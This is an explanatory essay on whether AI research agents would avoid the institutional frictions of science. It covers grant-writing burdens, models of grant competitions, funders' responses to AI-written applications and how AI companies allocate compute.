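# Would automated AI researchers escape the institutional frictions of science?

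## What automated researchers are, and what slows human science

An automated researcher is an AI system that works through most of a research project without a person directing each step. It is the most independent kind of research agent. Research agents are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out research steps, such as reading papers, writing and running code, designing experiments and writing up results. Developers build them from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some study AI itself, while others work in biology, mathematics or materials science.

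A scientist with a good idea usually has to win money for it, hold a post while working on it, get permission for the experiments and satisfy reviewers before colleagues will rely on the result. Institutional friction is the time and effort these steps take, as opposed to the difficulty of the scientific problem. An AI agent never comes up for tenure, but it still depends on institutions, because it runs on expensive computers that somebody owns and somebody has to find out whether its results are right.

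### What such systems do

An early case in AI research was Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that, ahead of a conference in April 2025, reviewers accepted three of Carl's four papers without knowing what Carl was. People had contributed to the papers to varying degrees.

In biology, the research lab FutureHouse has built two systems, Robin and Kosmos. Robin searched the literature, picked out a candidate drug for a disease that causes blindness, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. Kosmos, released in October 2025, is designed to handle the whole process from question to finding. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, the essayist cpwalker puts its accuracy at 85% on data analysis, 82% on literature review and 57.9% on interpreting what the results mean together. In mathematics,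 cpwalker reported in March 2026 that Google DeepMind's Aletheia had solved four open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. DeepMind's researchers reviewed 200 of its candidate solutions and judged 68.5% to be fundamentally flawed and only 6.5% to be correct answers to the problem as intended.

Scores like these go out of date within months, and Anthropic and OpenAI now publish their own measures of how far agents have taken over their in-house AI research. The division of labour is more informative than the scores. In each case, the agent produced candidate findings quickly, while people supplied the resources and decided which findings to believe.

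### Where human researchers' time goes

The most quoted figure on research bureaucracy comes from a 2012 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US federal agencies and the institutions they fund. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 13,453 lead scientists on federal grants who replied spent on average 42% of their research time on meeting requirements: 15.4% on writing proposals, 5.7% on administration before the award, 13.6% on administration after it, and 7.6% on reports. The remaining 57.7% went to active research.

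The number is a share of the research time spent on federal projects, so it excludes teaching and other work. More than a third of the "administration" is proposal writing. Respondents estimated from memory, and about three quarters of those invited did not answer; those most annoyed by paperwork may have been more likely to reply. Later figures add less confirmation than they seem to. Preliminary results of the 2018 survey, in University of Miami's *FDP Meeting* (2018), put the share at 44.3%. National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) gives "more than 40 percent", but it relies on the same series of surveys. A talk on that work with the same title, by Nichols, Pritt and Helman (2025), gives 44% and appears to rely on them too.

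Respondents in 2012 thought that enough administrative help would reduce the time lost from 42% only to about 31%, freeing some four hours a week. The 6% of scientists with the fewest administrative duties also put their loss at 31%. On these estimates, most of the burden is not clerical work that an assistant could take over.

British evidence is thinner. The *Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy* (2022), published by the British government's business department (BEIS), does not estimate the cost of bureaucracy because there is no agreed definition of unnecessary bureaucracy. For time use, it cites a 2016 University and College Union survey in which staff on research-only contracts spent around a third of their time on research. That figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is, since Chapman's breakdown of the same survey in *A New Model Research System* counts writing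 papers and supervising students separately from direct research.

*On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) gives a closer estimate for a single grant round. It surveyed Australian medical researchers about how long they had worked on the proposals they sent to the National Health and Medical Research Council in March 2012. New proposals took an average of 38 working days and resubmitted ones 28, for an overall average of 34. (The British review quotes 34 as the figure for new proposals.) Across all 3,727 proposals, the total was about 550 working years, with a 95% confidence interval of 513 to 589. The salaries for that time came to AU$66 million, compared with a budget of AU$458 million for the grants. The council funded 731 of the 3,570 proposals it reviewed, about one in five. Including the time spent on unsuccessful proposals, applicants therefore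 worked roughly 173 days for every grant awarded.

Success rates elsewhere look similar. The British review describes them as "often around 20%", and *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) cites around 19% for UKRI, Britain's main public research funder.

Herbert and colleagues found no sign that spending more time on a proposal improved its chance of success. Ten more days of a lead researcher's time went with a slightly lower chance, though the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers' own ranking of their proposals also didn't match what the panels chose. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists and also found no sign that more time helped. Lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal, and co-investigators spent 55. Academics who wrote more proposals did receive more money.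 Together, these findings suggest that the system rewards volume, and they point towards proposal inflation, the growth in applications when each one becomes easy to write.

Applications to a grant scheme run by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) rose from 1,881 in 2003 to 3,727 in 2012, and success rates fell. *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that when the council later cut the number of fields in its online form, applicants spent more time in total preparing applications.

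A small Australian scheme for health services research tried a more drastic cut. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes four rounds in 2012 and 2013, in which applicants spent about seven days on a proposal and had an answer in six to eight weeks. So a good part of the burden comes from rules that a funder can change. But the scheme made only 21 awards, worth AU$1.2 million, from 228 eligible applications, and its applicants spent about five times as many days per dollar awarded as those in the national round. The comparison is rough, since small grants always take more time per dollar, but a shorter form does not help much if many people fill it in for little money.

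Applicants carry most of the cost in Britain as well. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) studied four schemes at two British funders. They estimated that applying, reviewing and deciding cost 13% of the value of the grants, and that applicants bore 89% of that cost. Only 11% of the people they approached responded. They also note that some applicants benefit from the effort by sharpening their ideas or finding collaborators while writing.

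Delays add to the working time. The Australian national round took almost a year, from its opening in December to the announcement the following October or November. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, says that biomedical grants take 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and that journals now need months just to find willing reviewers, after which revisions can take years. He offers no measurements for the journals, so his account of them is only testimony.

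Career pressures also slow science, in ways that records of working hours don't capture. Scientists are 45 on average when they receive their first major independent grant, according to a former official of the US National Institutes of Health whom Requarth cites. Requarth argues that people who must prove themselves before a tenure review choose safe projects that will yield papers. In a 2015 Pew survey that he quotes, 69% of the American scientists questioned said that projects expected to give quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. Scientists who succeed early also tend to attract more money and attention regardless of the merit of their later work, a pattern known as cumulative advantage or the Matthew effect.

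Scientists also spend time getting their work approved. In a survey by Schneider and colleagues, those who worked with human or animal subjects named committee review of that work as by far the most time-consuming requirement. Researchers also face a growing number of rules. According to the National Academies, 62% of the US research regulations and policies that agencies adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024.

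### Harder ideas are a separate problem

Institutional friction is one explanation for slow progress. A rival explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find because earlier researchers made the easiest discoveries, so each further advance takes more people, better instruments or longer training. This could slow a field down even if it had no grant paperwork.

The difference matters because removing friction gives a gain only once. Suppose the American scientists recovered their entire 42% and spent it on equally good research. Their research time would rise by a factor of 1/0.577, or about 1.7. Now suppose that the effort behind each advance doubles every ten years (a rate chosen purely for illustration). Rising difficulty would cancel the whole gain in about eight years and then continue to slow progress. Agents free of every committee would face the same rising difficulty. Running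 more of them could offset it, since copying an agent is much quicker than training a scientist, but only for as long as somebody paid for the copies.

The two explanations are hard to separate in practice. cpwalker and Requarth both report an analysis of 41 million papers by Hao, Xu and colleagues, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrinks by nearly 5%. Requarth blames the reward system, which rewards output. cpwalker adds a technical reason, which is that AI works best where data are plentiful and answers are easy to check. The study covers people using AI tools, and energetic scientists may adopt new tools sooner, which could explain some of their higher output. Agents with no career to protect would make a better test, because if they crowd into the same well-studied topics, career pressure cannot be the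 whole reason.

### Two expectations

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. cpwalker recounts that in February 2026 Amodei was 90% confident that AI systems able to do research at the level of Nobel laureates would exist within ten years. Sam Rodriques, who heads FutureHouse, expects AI to "massively accelerate the pace of science". These forecasts are about ability. Amodei lists the speed of the physical world, scarce data and regulation among the limits on what intelligence can do, and he does not claim that institutions will disappear. One could still argue that automated researchers would escape the institutional frictions of science. An agent needs no salary or reputation, so nobody has to run a competition for them. It can start the next experiment as soon as the last one ends, and its copies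 have no reason to hide results from one another.

Blekhman expects much less. He argues that biomedical research is held up by grants, ethics approvals, patient recruitment and mouse breeding, and that AI speeds up almost none of this. If reading and forming hypotheses make up 5% of a project's duration, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. His best example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it uses an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as proof that the AI was not the bottleneck, which seems right. If the company's account is accurate, the example also suggests that a determined owner can pay to avoid a good deal of institutional delay.

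Requarth also sees institutions as the bottleneck, and compares faster tools to adding lanes to a road where traffic is waiting at a tollbooth. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Undark that science is a shared human practice, and that a predictive model captures only a small part of it.

The dispute is partly about whether thinking and the other ingredients of research are complements or substitutes. Two inputs are complements if more of one helps little without the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Blekhman's argument depends on their being complements, since a better hypothesis is of little use until the mice needed to test it have grown. The optimists' argument depends on some substitution, such as a well-chosen experiment that makes ten others unnecessary.

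Blekhman and Requarth argue that human institutions will keep slowing AI down. A stronger sceptical claim, which neither makes, is that agents would reproduce the frictions among themselves, with their own queues for resources, reputations and gatekeepers, even if no human institution stood in the way. Researchers have begun to build communities of agents that run on grants and peer review, and these bear directly on that claim.

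### Sorting frictions by cause

The surveys sort lost time by activity, such as writing proposals or filing reports, but guessing what would happen to agents requires sorting it by cause.

| Cause | Forms it takes in human science | What agents might meet instead |
|---|---|---|
| Human needs and careers | Salaries, tenure, long training, visas, rivalry for credit | Possibly nothing |
| Scarce resources with rival claimants | Grant competitions, waiting lists for instruments | Rationing of computing capacity and laboratory time |
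| The need to check other people's claims | Peer review, replication | Review of far more results than before |
| The authority of owners and the law | Ethics approval, audits, contracts | Company priorities, legal approval, safety checks |

Of the frictions that slow science, only those that come from human needs and careers depend on the researcher being human. Visa delays exist because people have to cross borders, and tenure exists because people want a secure living. Neither reason applies to an automated researcher.

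Scarcity is different, because a funder with money for one proposal in five has to turn away four, whoever wrote them. For agents, the scarce resource is often compute, the processing capacity that AI models and experiments run on, measured in chip-hours or dollars. Compute allocation, the decision about which projects may use a limited supply, is the closest equivalent to a grant panel's work. It doesn't have to involve long application forms, but some projects would still be refused.

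Readers cannot tell from a paper alone whether its claims hold, so someone has to verify them by review, by rerunning code, by formal proof or by replication. Claims about a drug or a material also need laboratory validation, which means testing the hypothesis by physical experiment. Most of Aletheia's 200 candidate solutions were flawed, which shows why a faster author does not remove this work. If agents produce results faster than anyone can check them, a backlog of unchecked or untested work builds up.

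Rules from owners and legislators mostly protect people other than the researcher. Ethics committees protect patients and audits protect taxpayers' money, and both purposes remain when software designs the study. Agents may also face controls that human scientists never did. One example is a safety gate, a check that an AI model must pass before its developer may train it further, run it or release it.

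The sorting suggests the hypothesis that automated researchers will avoid the frictions that come from human needs and careers, and will face the others in a changed form. Nobody can yet say how much time that would save, because a single activity often has several causes. An Australian proposal was 80 to 120 pages long, and Herbert and colleagues counted just nine pages that held the key scientific information for judging it. A scientist writes those pages partly to keep a job, partly to compete for a limited budget and partly to satisfy an administrator, and no survey shows how the 38 days divide among those reasons.

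The hypothesis could also be wrong in two ways. Frictions that look permanent would shrink if compute became so cheap that nobody had to ration it, or if agents could check one another reliably. And if agents with no career to lose still chased reputation and flooded reviewers with proposals, even the frictions that look most human would turn out to have another source.

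## Grant writing, careers and paperwork

The frictions that automated researchers are most likely to escape are those that come from human needs and careers. This argument applies to agents in every science, from AI research to biology, because it depends on whether the researcher is human and hardly at all on the subject.

### What an agent can do without

Many American medical researchers have to raise much of their own salary. In R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others*, Donna Ginther, who studies research funding, says that for medical school faculty, holding several grants is "the difference between eating and not eating". An AI agent costs money only while it runs, so its operator can switch it off between projects and doesn't need a steady supply of grants to keep a team together.

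For people, a grant can also decide where they work, or whether they stay in research at all. Times Higher Education's *If the ERC is the victim of its own success* describes how winners of grants from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, can take the money to another institution or use it to bargain for a more stable post. The neuroscientist Bart De Strooper says that before the ERC opened in 2007, young scientists who didn't want to move had to wait for their professor to retire or die. An agent doesn't have to wait for a post to open, and a rejection can't drive it out of the profession. If its owner allowed it, it could spend a year on the kind of long-shot project that Requarth thinks tenure reviews discourage.

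Copying a trained model replaces most of what universities do to recruit and train researchers. A laboratory that wants fifty more chemists for three months has to advertise, interview, perhaps sponsor visas, and then find the chemists other work when the three months end. Each chemist also needs years of training. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can then start another copy whenever a chip is free. But copying doesn't add variety, because fifty copies of one model have learned from the same text and probably share the same blind spots, whereas fifty chemists from different laboratories would catch some of one another's mistakes.

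A scientist who spends a month writing a grant proposal loses a month of research. An operator of automated researchers can have one copy write the proposal while the others continue the experiments, so the proposal takes some compute but very little research time. If scientists lost time only because they need pay, jobs, visas and sleep, automated researchers would lose almost no time.

### The owner still has to apply

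The weak point in this argument is that somebody owns the agent and has to pay for the chips it runs on. A university laboratory gets much of its money from grants, so the person who runs the laboratory still has to apply for them.

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) presents a mathematical model that splits the winner's reward into the scientific value of the project and a private reward, such as promotion or prestige, which does nothing for the funder. In the model, private rewards make applicants work harder on proposals without changing which projects win. An AI agent has no use for a private reward, but the applicant named on the form is a person who wants the promotion just as much when an agent helps with the proposal.

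People with careers seem to spend the time AI saves them on more countable output, such as papers. Requarth cites an analysis of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review), in which the use of language models was associated with up to 60% more manuscripts per scientist. Among papers written with AI help, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published, the reverse of the historical pattern. These findings are correlational, but they fit the idea that the pressure to publish now falls on the AI's user rather than on the AI.

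Automated researchers escape grant writing more completely when their owner already has the money. A company that pays for its own agents writes no grant applications, although its teams still compete for compute.

### What cheap applications do to a grant round

Writing a grant application used to take long enough to put some people off. In an Australian survey, a new proposal took 38 working days on average. Barnett (2026), a statistician who worked on that survey, fears a system that rewards "a few hours of interaction with AI" in *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*.

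One might expect scientists to get most of those days back. A simple model shows why they might not. Suppose a funder offers *k* awards, each worth *V* to the winner, and an application costs *c* to prepare. If *n* applications arrive and all have the same chance, each wins with probability *k/n*, so sending one brings in (*k/n*)*V* on average. As long as that is more than *c*, somebody gains by sending another. Entry stops when

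(*k/n*)*V* = *c*, which gives *n* = *kV/c*.

Suppose a funder offers 10 awards worth 100 each. It receives 200 applications if each application costs 5, and 2,000 if agents cut that cost to 0.5. In the table, reviewing one application is one unit of work, and the last row adds a limit of 400 applications.

| | Cost per application | Applications | Chance of winning | Total writing cost | Reviewing load |
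|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write | 5 | 200 | 5% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Agents write | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents write, with a limit | 0.5 | 400 | 2.5% | 200 | 400 |

Without a limit, applicants keep entering until their total writing cost, *n* times *c*, equals the total value of the awards, *kV*, so the total stays at 1,000. If the cost of writing each application falls to a tenth, applicants submit ten times as many, and reviewers have ten times as many to read.

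The model assumes that all applications are equally good, that applicants care only about their average return, that the number and value of the awards stay fixed, and that applicants pay nothing towards reviewing. Its most important assumption is that anyone may apply as often as they like. The last row of the table drops that assumption, which changes the result. Applicants then spend 200 to win awards worth 1,000, and keep the other 800. Making applications easier to write can therefore save a great deal of effort, provided something else limits the number of applications.

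Career rewards increase this waste. If winning also brings the applicant a promotion worth 25, each award is worth 125 to them. If each application still costs 5, the funder receives 250 of them. Applicants then spend a total of 1,250 to win funding for science worth 1,000.

Gross and Bergstrom's model is richer. Their applicants have projects of different value and choose how strong a proposal to write. An applicant with a project of value *v* picks the strength *x* that maximises

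(*v*₀ + *v*)*η*(*x*) − (1 − *s*)*c*(*v*, *x*).

Here *v*₀ is the private reward, *η*(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins, and *c*(*v*, *x*) is the science the applicant gives up to write it. The share of that effort recovered because writing sharpens ideas is *s* (*k* in the original). As the funded proportion shrinks, applicants must work harder for the same chance or accept a smaller chance for the same work. If reviewers judge perfectly and can fund only one proposal out of very many, the effort wasted on writing cancels the whole value of the funded science. With private rewards added, a competition with few awards can leave science worse off than no competition would. Gross and Bergstrom chose their numerical values for illustration, so the model gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

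Gross and Bergstrom's 2019 paper doesn't discuss agents, but its equations have implications for them. If software cut the effort needed to bring any proposal to a given strength by a factor of ten, applicants would put in as much effort as before and submit stronger proposals. In the free-entry model, they would also put in the same effort, but submit more proposals instead of stronger ones. Real applicants would presumably do some of both. Gross and Bergstrom leave out the work of reviewing, which accounts for most of the harm in the free-entry model.

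Automating proposal writing could also make grant competitions worse at selecting good ideas. Gross and Bergstrom say that proposals are useful for screening because a good idea is easier to write a strong proposal about than a poor one. Proposals would lose much of that usefulness if an agent could write up a poor idea just as convincingly.

### What funders have seen

Grant applications are rising quickly. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* summarises an analysis by Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, the institute's director. At 12 funders, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. In the free-entry model, a fall of about 36% in the cost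 of applying would produce a 57% rise.

AI may not be the only cause of the rise in applications. Rees and Wilsdon themselves write that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" AI's role, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Applications also grew before chatbots existed. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* reports that proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had risen by 40% since 2001 while success rates fell. It explains this with a "Scientist's Dilemma", in which each scientist gains by sending more proposals, but the pool of money stays the same and everybody loses time.

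The newest European figures are also hard to attribute to AI. According to ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*, the ERC received 7,710 applications for its Starting Grants in the round that closed in October 2026, 60% more than a year earlier. It expects to fund about 373, or one in twenty. But the ERC had also widened eligibility from two to seven years after the doctorate to anything up to ten years, which would have brought in more applications even if nobody had used AI.

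People who read applications disagree about their quality. In Rees and Wilsdon's data, 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, down from 20% in 2018. Mari Moora of the University of Tartu, a former ERC panel member, told ERR News that average scientific quality had not risen, and that many of the applications she took to be AI-written were dull and lacked original ideas. Some cited sources that do not exist. Both accounts could be true if AI makes weak ideas presentable enough to pass a threshold. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees calls this "quality compression", in which the worst proposals improve, the best stay the same, and panels find it harder to tell them apart.

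The most careful evidence on AI-written proposals comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which used confidential submissions from two large American universities, including rejected ones. The researchers estimated from word patterns how much of each abstract a language model had written, and compared proposals by the same investigator. At the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, high AI use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than low use. At the National Science Foundation, they found no significant link. At both agencies, proposals with more AI use were more similar to what the agency had funded the year before. Wording alone doesn't seem to explain this, because having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 hardly changed their measured similarity.

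Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) presents this as cause and effect, but Qian and colleagues report only a correlation. Investigators might use AI more when their idea is already routine. If the NIH advantage is real, it is an advantage over other applicants for a fixed budget, so it would disappear once everybody wrote that way. The drift towards familiar topics could remain.

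Measuring AI use may get harder. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 funded abstracts for words that language models overuse, and found them 27% to 54% more common after ChatGPT's release, depending on the funder. At the NSF and UKRI, the rate has recently fallen well below its peak. Naser warns that newer models may use fewer of these words, or that writers may have learned to avoid them, so the drop doesn't prove that scientists are using AI less.

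### Limits on applications

NIH (2025) responded by limiting each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year, starting with the 25 September 2025 application deadline. Training and conference grants are exempt. NIH said that large numbers of applications from one person "may unfairly strain" the review process, and it had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. In the same notice, NIH says that it will not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas, and that it may suspend or end a grant if it detects AI after making the award.

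The cap of six applications a year stops the extreme cases, but the agency says few investigators ever sent more than that. It does little to limit a general rise in applications. If 400 people were eligible in the worked example, the cap would allow 2,400 applications, more than the 2,000 that free entry produces. A cap of one each would give the result in the last row of the table.

NIH counts applications by investigator, so a laboratory with one principal investigator can submit six whether it has a thousand agents or none. The rule on originality has also created paperwork. In *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, the University of California, San Francisco tells its investigators to certify that no section of their application is substantially AI-written. Rees and Wilsdon think such bans are impossible to enforce, and Rees says that attempts to detect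 AI text produce many false positives.

NIH has since asked for comments on a different limit, on how many major grants an investigator may hold at a time. R&D World reports that the agency is considering a maximum of two, three or four, and expects a four-grant cap to let it support 1,900 more investigators. The proposal targets cumulative advantage. It would not directly reduce the number of applications, and might attract new ones by leaving more money for people who hold no grant.

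The ERC tried to make rejected applicants wait longer before reapplying. In *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, Leptin (2026) said this was because applications had risen sharply, and panels that used to discuss between 50 and 150 proposals in a week now faced more than 250. Over 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and within a fortnight the ERC had dropped the plan for all grants except its Synergy Grants, which go to small groups of lead scientists. Limiting applications saves effort for scientists as a group, but the people it shuts out lose their chance at funding and can organise against the limit.

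The protesters preferred a two-stage application with a short first stage, according to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*. Gross and Bergstrom recount that two NSF divisions switched to a two-stage competition in 2012, partly to reduce applicants' workload, but the total workload hardly fell and the NSF later dropped the scheme. A short first stage might still reduce reviewers' work, but if agents write it, it also becomes the easiest part to submit in bulk.

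In September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures meant to halve grant processing times by 2031. One is "demand management", which UKRI will carry out with universities when it expects many applications. In practice this often means that each university chooses which of its researchers may apply, so some of the competition moves to an internal committee. UKRI will also interview applicants for higher-risk awards and make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Distributed review copes well with a surge in applications because each new applicant is also a reviewer, but applicants who have an AI agent write their proposals may have it write the reviews too.

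### Lotteries and grants without proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws the winners from those at random. Applicants have less reason to polish their proposals, because a place in the draw is worth less than a grant and is easier to get. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a lottery's efficiency depends on the share of proposals that qualify, not the share that win. If 45% qualify, the lottery is as efficient as an ordinary competition that funds 45%, even when there is only enough money to fund 15%. However, the funded projects have lower value on average. By 2019 the Volkswagen Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council had begun using partial lotteries for riskier research.

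This result assumes a fixed pool of possible applicants, which is less plausible with agents. The free-entry model is already a lottery, since every application has the same chance, and it still attracts 2,000 applications. A lottery removes the incentive to write a better proposal, but applicants can still improve their chances by submitting another one. A funder that expects agents to write applications would therefore need to cap the number of applications as well as use a lottery.

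Funders could also stop asking for proposals. Gross and Bergstrom suggest rewarding finished research, or letting programme officers look for promising people themselves, so that the effort scientists put into winning funding produces science instead of paperwork. Rees and Wilsdon likewise want funders to give more weight to the research team and its record. These approaches have familiar drawbacks. Money goes to those who already had it, newcomers struggle to get in, and scientists start to aim at whatever the funder counts. The Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI?* adds that a track record is useful only if the published record behind it is reliable, which AI could undermine. An agent that can write forty applications can also help write forty papers, so judging people by their publications may only move the excess submissions from funders to journals.

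### AI as the judge

If agents multiply the applications, agents could also read them. Mangalam (2025), in *Breaking the Gatekeepers*, argues that peer review of grants has become a self-reinforcing system that favours senior scientists and is better at preserving consensus than at finding new ideas. Mangalam suggests that AI evaluation could reduce bias and open the way for younger people. Rees and Wilsdon propose a more limited role for AI, building a profile of each candidate and helping to draw up a shortlist, and they warn that it could reinforce the advantage of those who have already succeeded.

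An early attempt in Britain went badly. CRANE, a research network that UKRI supports, used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person had read them, Times Higher Education reported in September (*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After academics protested, the network promised to look at all the applications again (*Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, Times Higher Education, 2026), so using AI ended up adding a second round of review. The episode shows how little academics trust such a filter, but not whether the AI chose badly.

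Moora expects AI to favour familiar ideas, because it can judge them only by what it has learned. Rees worries about a loop in which agents write proposals and other agents trained on the same material review them, until the system measures only how well an agent imitates what funders have rewarded in the past. Qian and colleagues' findings suggest that the writing half of that loop may already be forming.

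Human panels have a similar bias, which AI could inherit. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two proposals, one to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers and the other to study a widely used English-language system. The second has data, measures and early results, so a panel can reasonably call it more feasible. If feasibility decides every round, the smaller language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. An AI that scored feasibility accurately would make the same choice faster. Trattner and LaRosa want funders to support worthwhile questions that are not yet ready to compete.

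UKRI plans to begin by testing an AI on past applications and comparing its conclusions with the panels' decisions. The trial is safe because nobody's grant depends on it, but it can't settle Mangalam's claim. Close agreement would show that the AI can reproduce the panels' judgement, including any prejudice in it. Where the two disagree, the trial can't show which was right, because UKRI may never learn how the projects it rejected would have gone. A funder could find out by funding a random sample of the disputed proposals and following the results for several years.

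## Compute budgets and company priorities

A company that pays for its own agents doesn't have to persuade a funder, but it still has to decide which projects get computing time. This problem is most acute in AI research, where the experiments are themselves computations. An agent in biology uses chips to think, then waits for a laboratory to run the experiment. To learn whether a new training method works, an AI researcher trains models with it, often many times and at several sizes. Agents that do AI research therefore need compute both to run themselves and to run their experiments. The company uses the same chips to train its next product and serve its customers.

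Every working copy of an agent occupies chips. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a research question and $3,000 worth of model time, which the agents used up in just over two days. At that rate, keeping a thousand such projects running all year would cost roughly half a billion dollars at list prices. A company that runs its own model pays less than the list price, but if customers want more computing than its chips can supply, it also gives up the income from every hour its agents use. OpenAI seems to be in that position, since its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6 described a "compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity".

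Agents can also get more out of the available compute. In the same announcement, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol achieved several efficiency gains autonomously. But some gains of this kind have a low limit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can be improved by at most a factor of two.

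### Where the chips go

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. The best-known estimate is for OpenAI in 2024 and comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. Inference was therefore a little over a quarter of the total.

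About a tenth of OpenAI's research and development money paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

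| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough. The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. OpenAI also spread its research compute costs over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess how many. For MiniMax, one video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training cost, and Denain and Wu could only place that model's cost between $5 million and $51 million. The figures also measure spending, and experiments probably get a smaller share of the computing than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix failed jobs or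 wait between runs.

Even so, exploration clearly takes most of the research budget, and automated researchers would do more of it. If a company already uses nine-tenths of its R&D compute to try things out, it would have little to spare for a large increase in the number of ideas worth trying.

Compute budgets have grown quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It puts OpenAI's commitments for all compute in 2026 at around $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 total. Yet Fortune (2026) reported in January that established AI companies frequently complain that they lack the data-centre capacity for blue-sky research.

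Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of AI companies' research budgets is spent on running models for research. They quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, this one must have started at 1% or less, and it could still be small.

None of the three breakdowns lists safety research separately, and OpenAI has not explained publicly how it distinguishes "training" from "research" compute. An outsider can't tell whether a safety team gets more or less compute than a product team of the same size.

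### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee at a company. Each copy would have the same skills as the employee and think 30 times as fast, so research labour would rise 900-fold. Compute for training and experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough additional compute to run all the copies.

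Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said their field already had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. The group's estimates of how much faster AI would progress overall ranged from 2 to 20 times, all far below 900, and they stressed how unsure they were.

The researchers expected agents to get more out of each experiment. Agents could watch every run, stop the hopeless ones early and catch subtle mistakes, including running an experiment correctly to answer a misguided question. They could also read the entire literature before choosing what to try. One researcher thought that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, so better choices might bring enormous gains. Another replied, in effect, that good researchers already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do.

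Small experiments would gain the most from automation, because most of the effort goes into writing code, which agents could do almost instantly. Big training runs would gain less, because teams usually remove the bugs at a small scale first. But small experiments can't always replace big ones. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for large language models, but might have shown no benefit on a model as small as GPT-2. A company that tested ideas only in small experiments would miss methods that help only large models.

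One interviewee also expected gains from a better-run organisation. In human companies, executives become bottlenecks for information and some teams do work of doubtful value, and a company of AI copies might avoid both problems. The interviewee doubted that this would matter much, since most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies run anyway. These comments are the closest the interviews come to discussing institutional friction.

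Another predicted that companies would have some of their agents earn money to buy more chips. If so, fundraising would return in a new form, with some agents doing paid work for customers to fund other agents' research.

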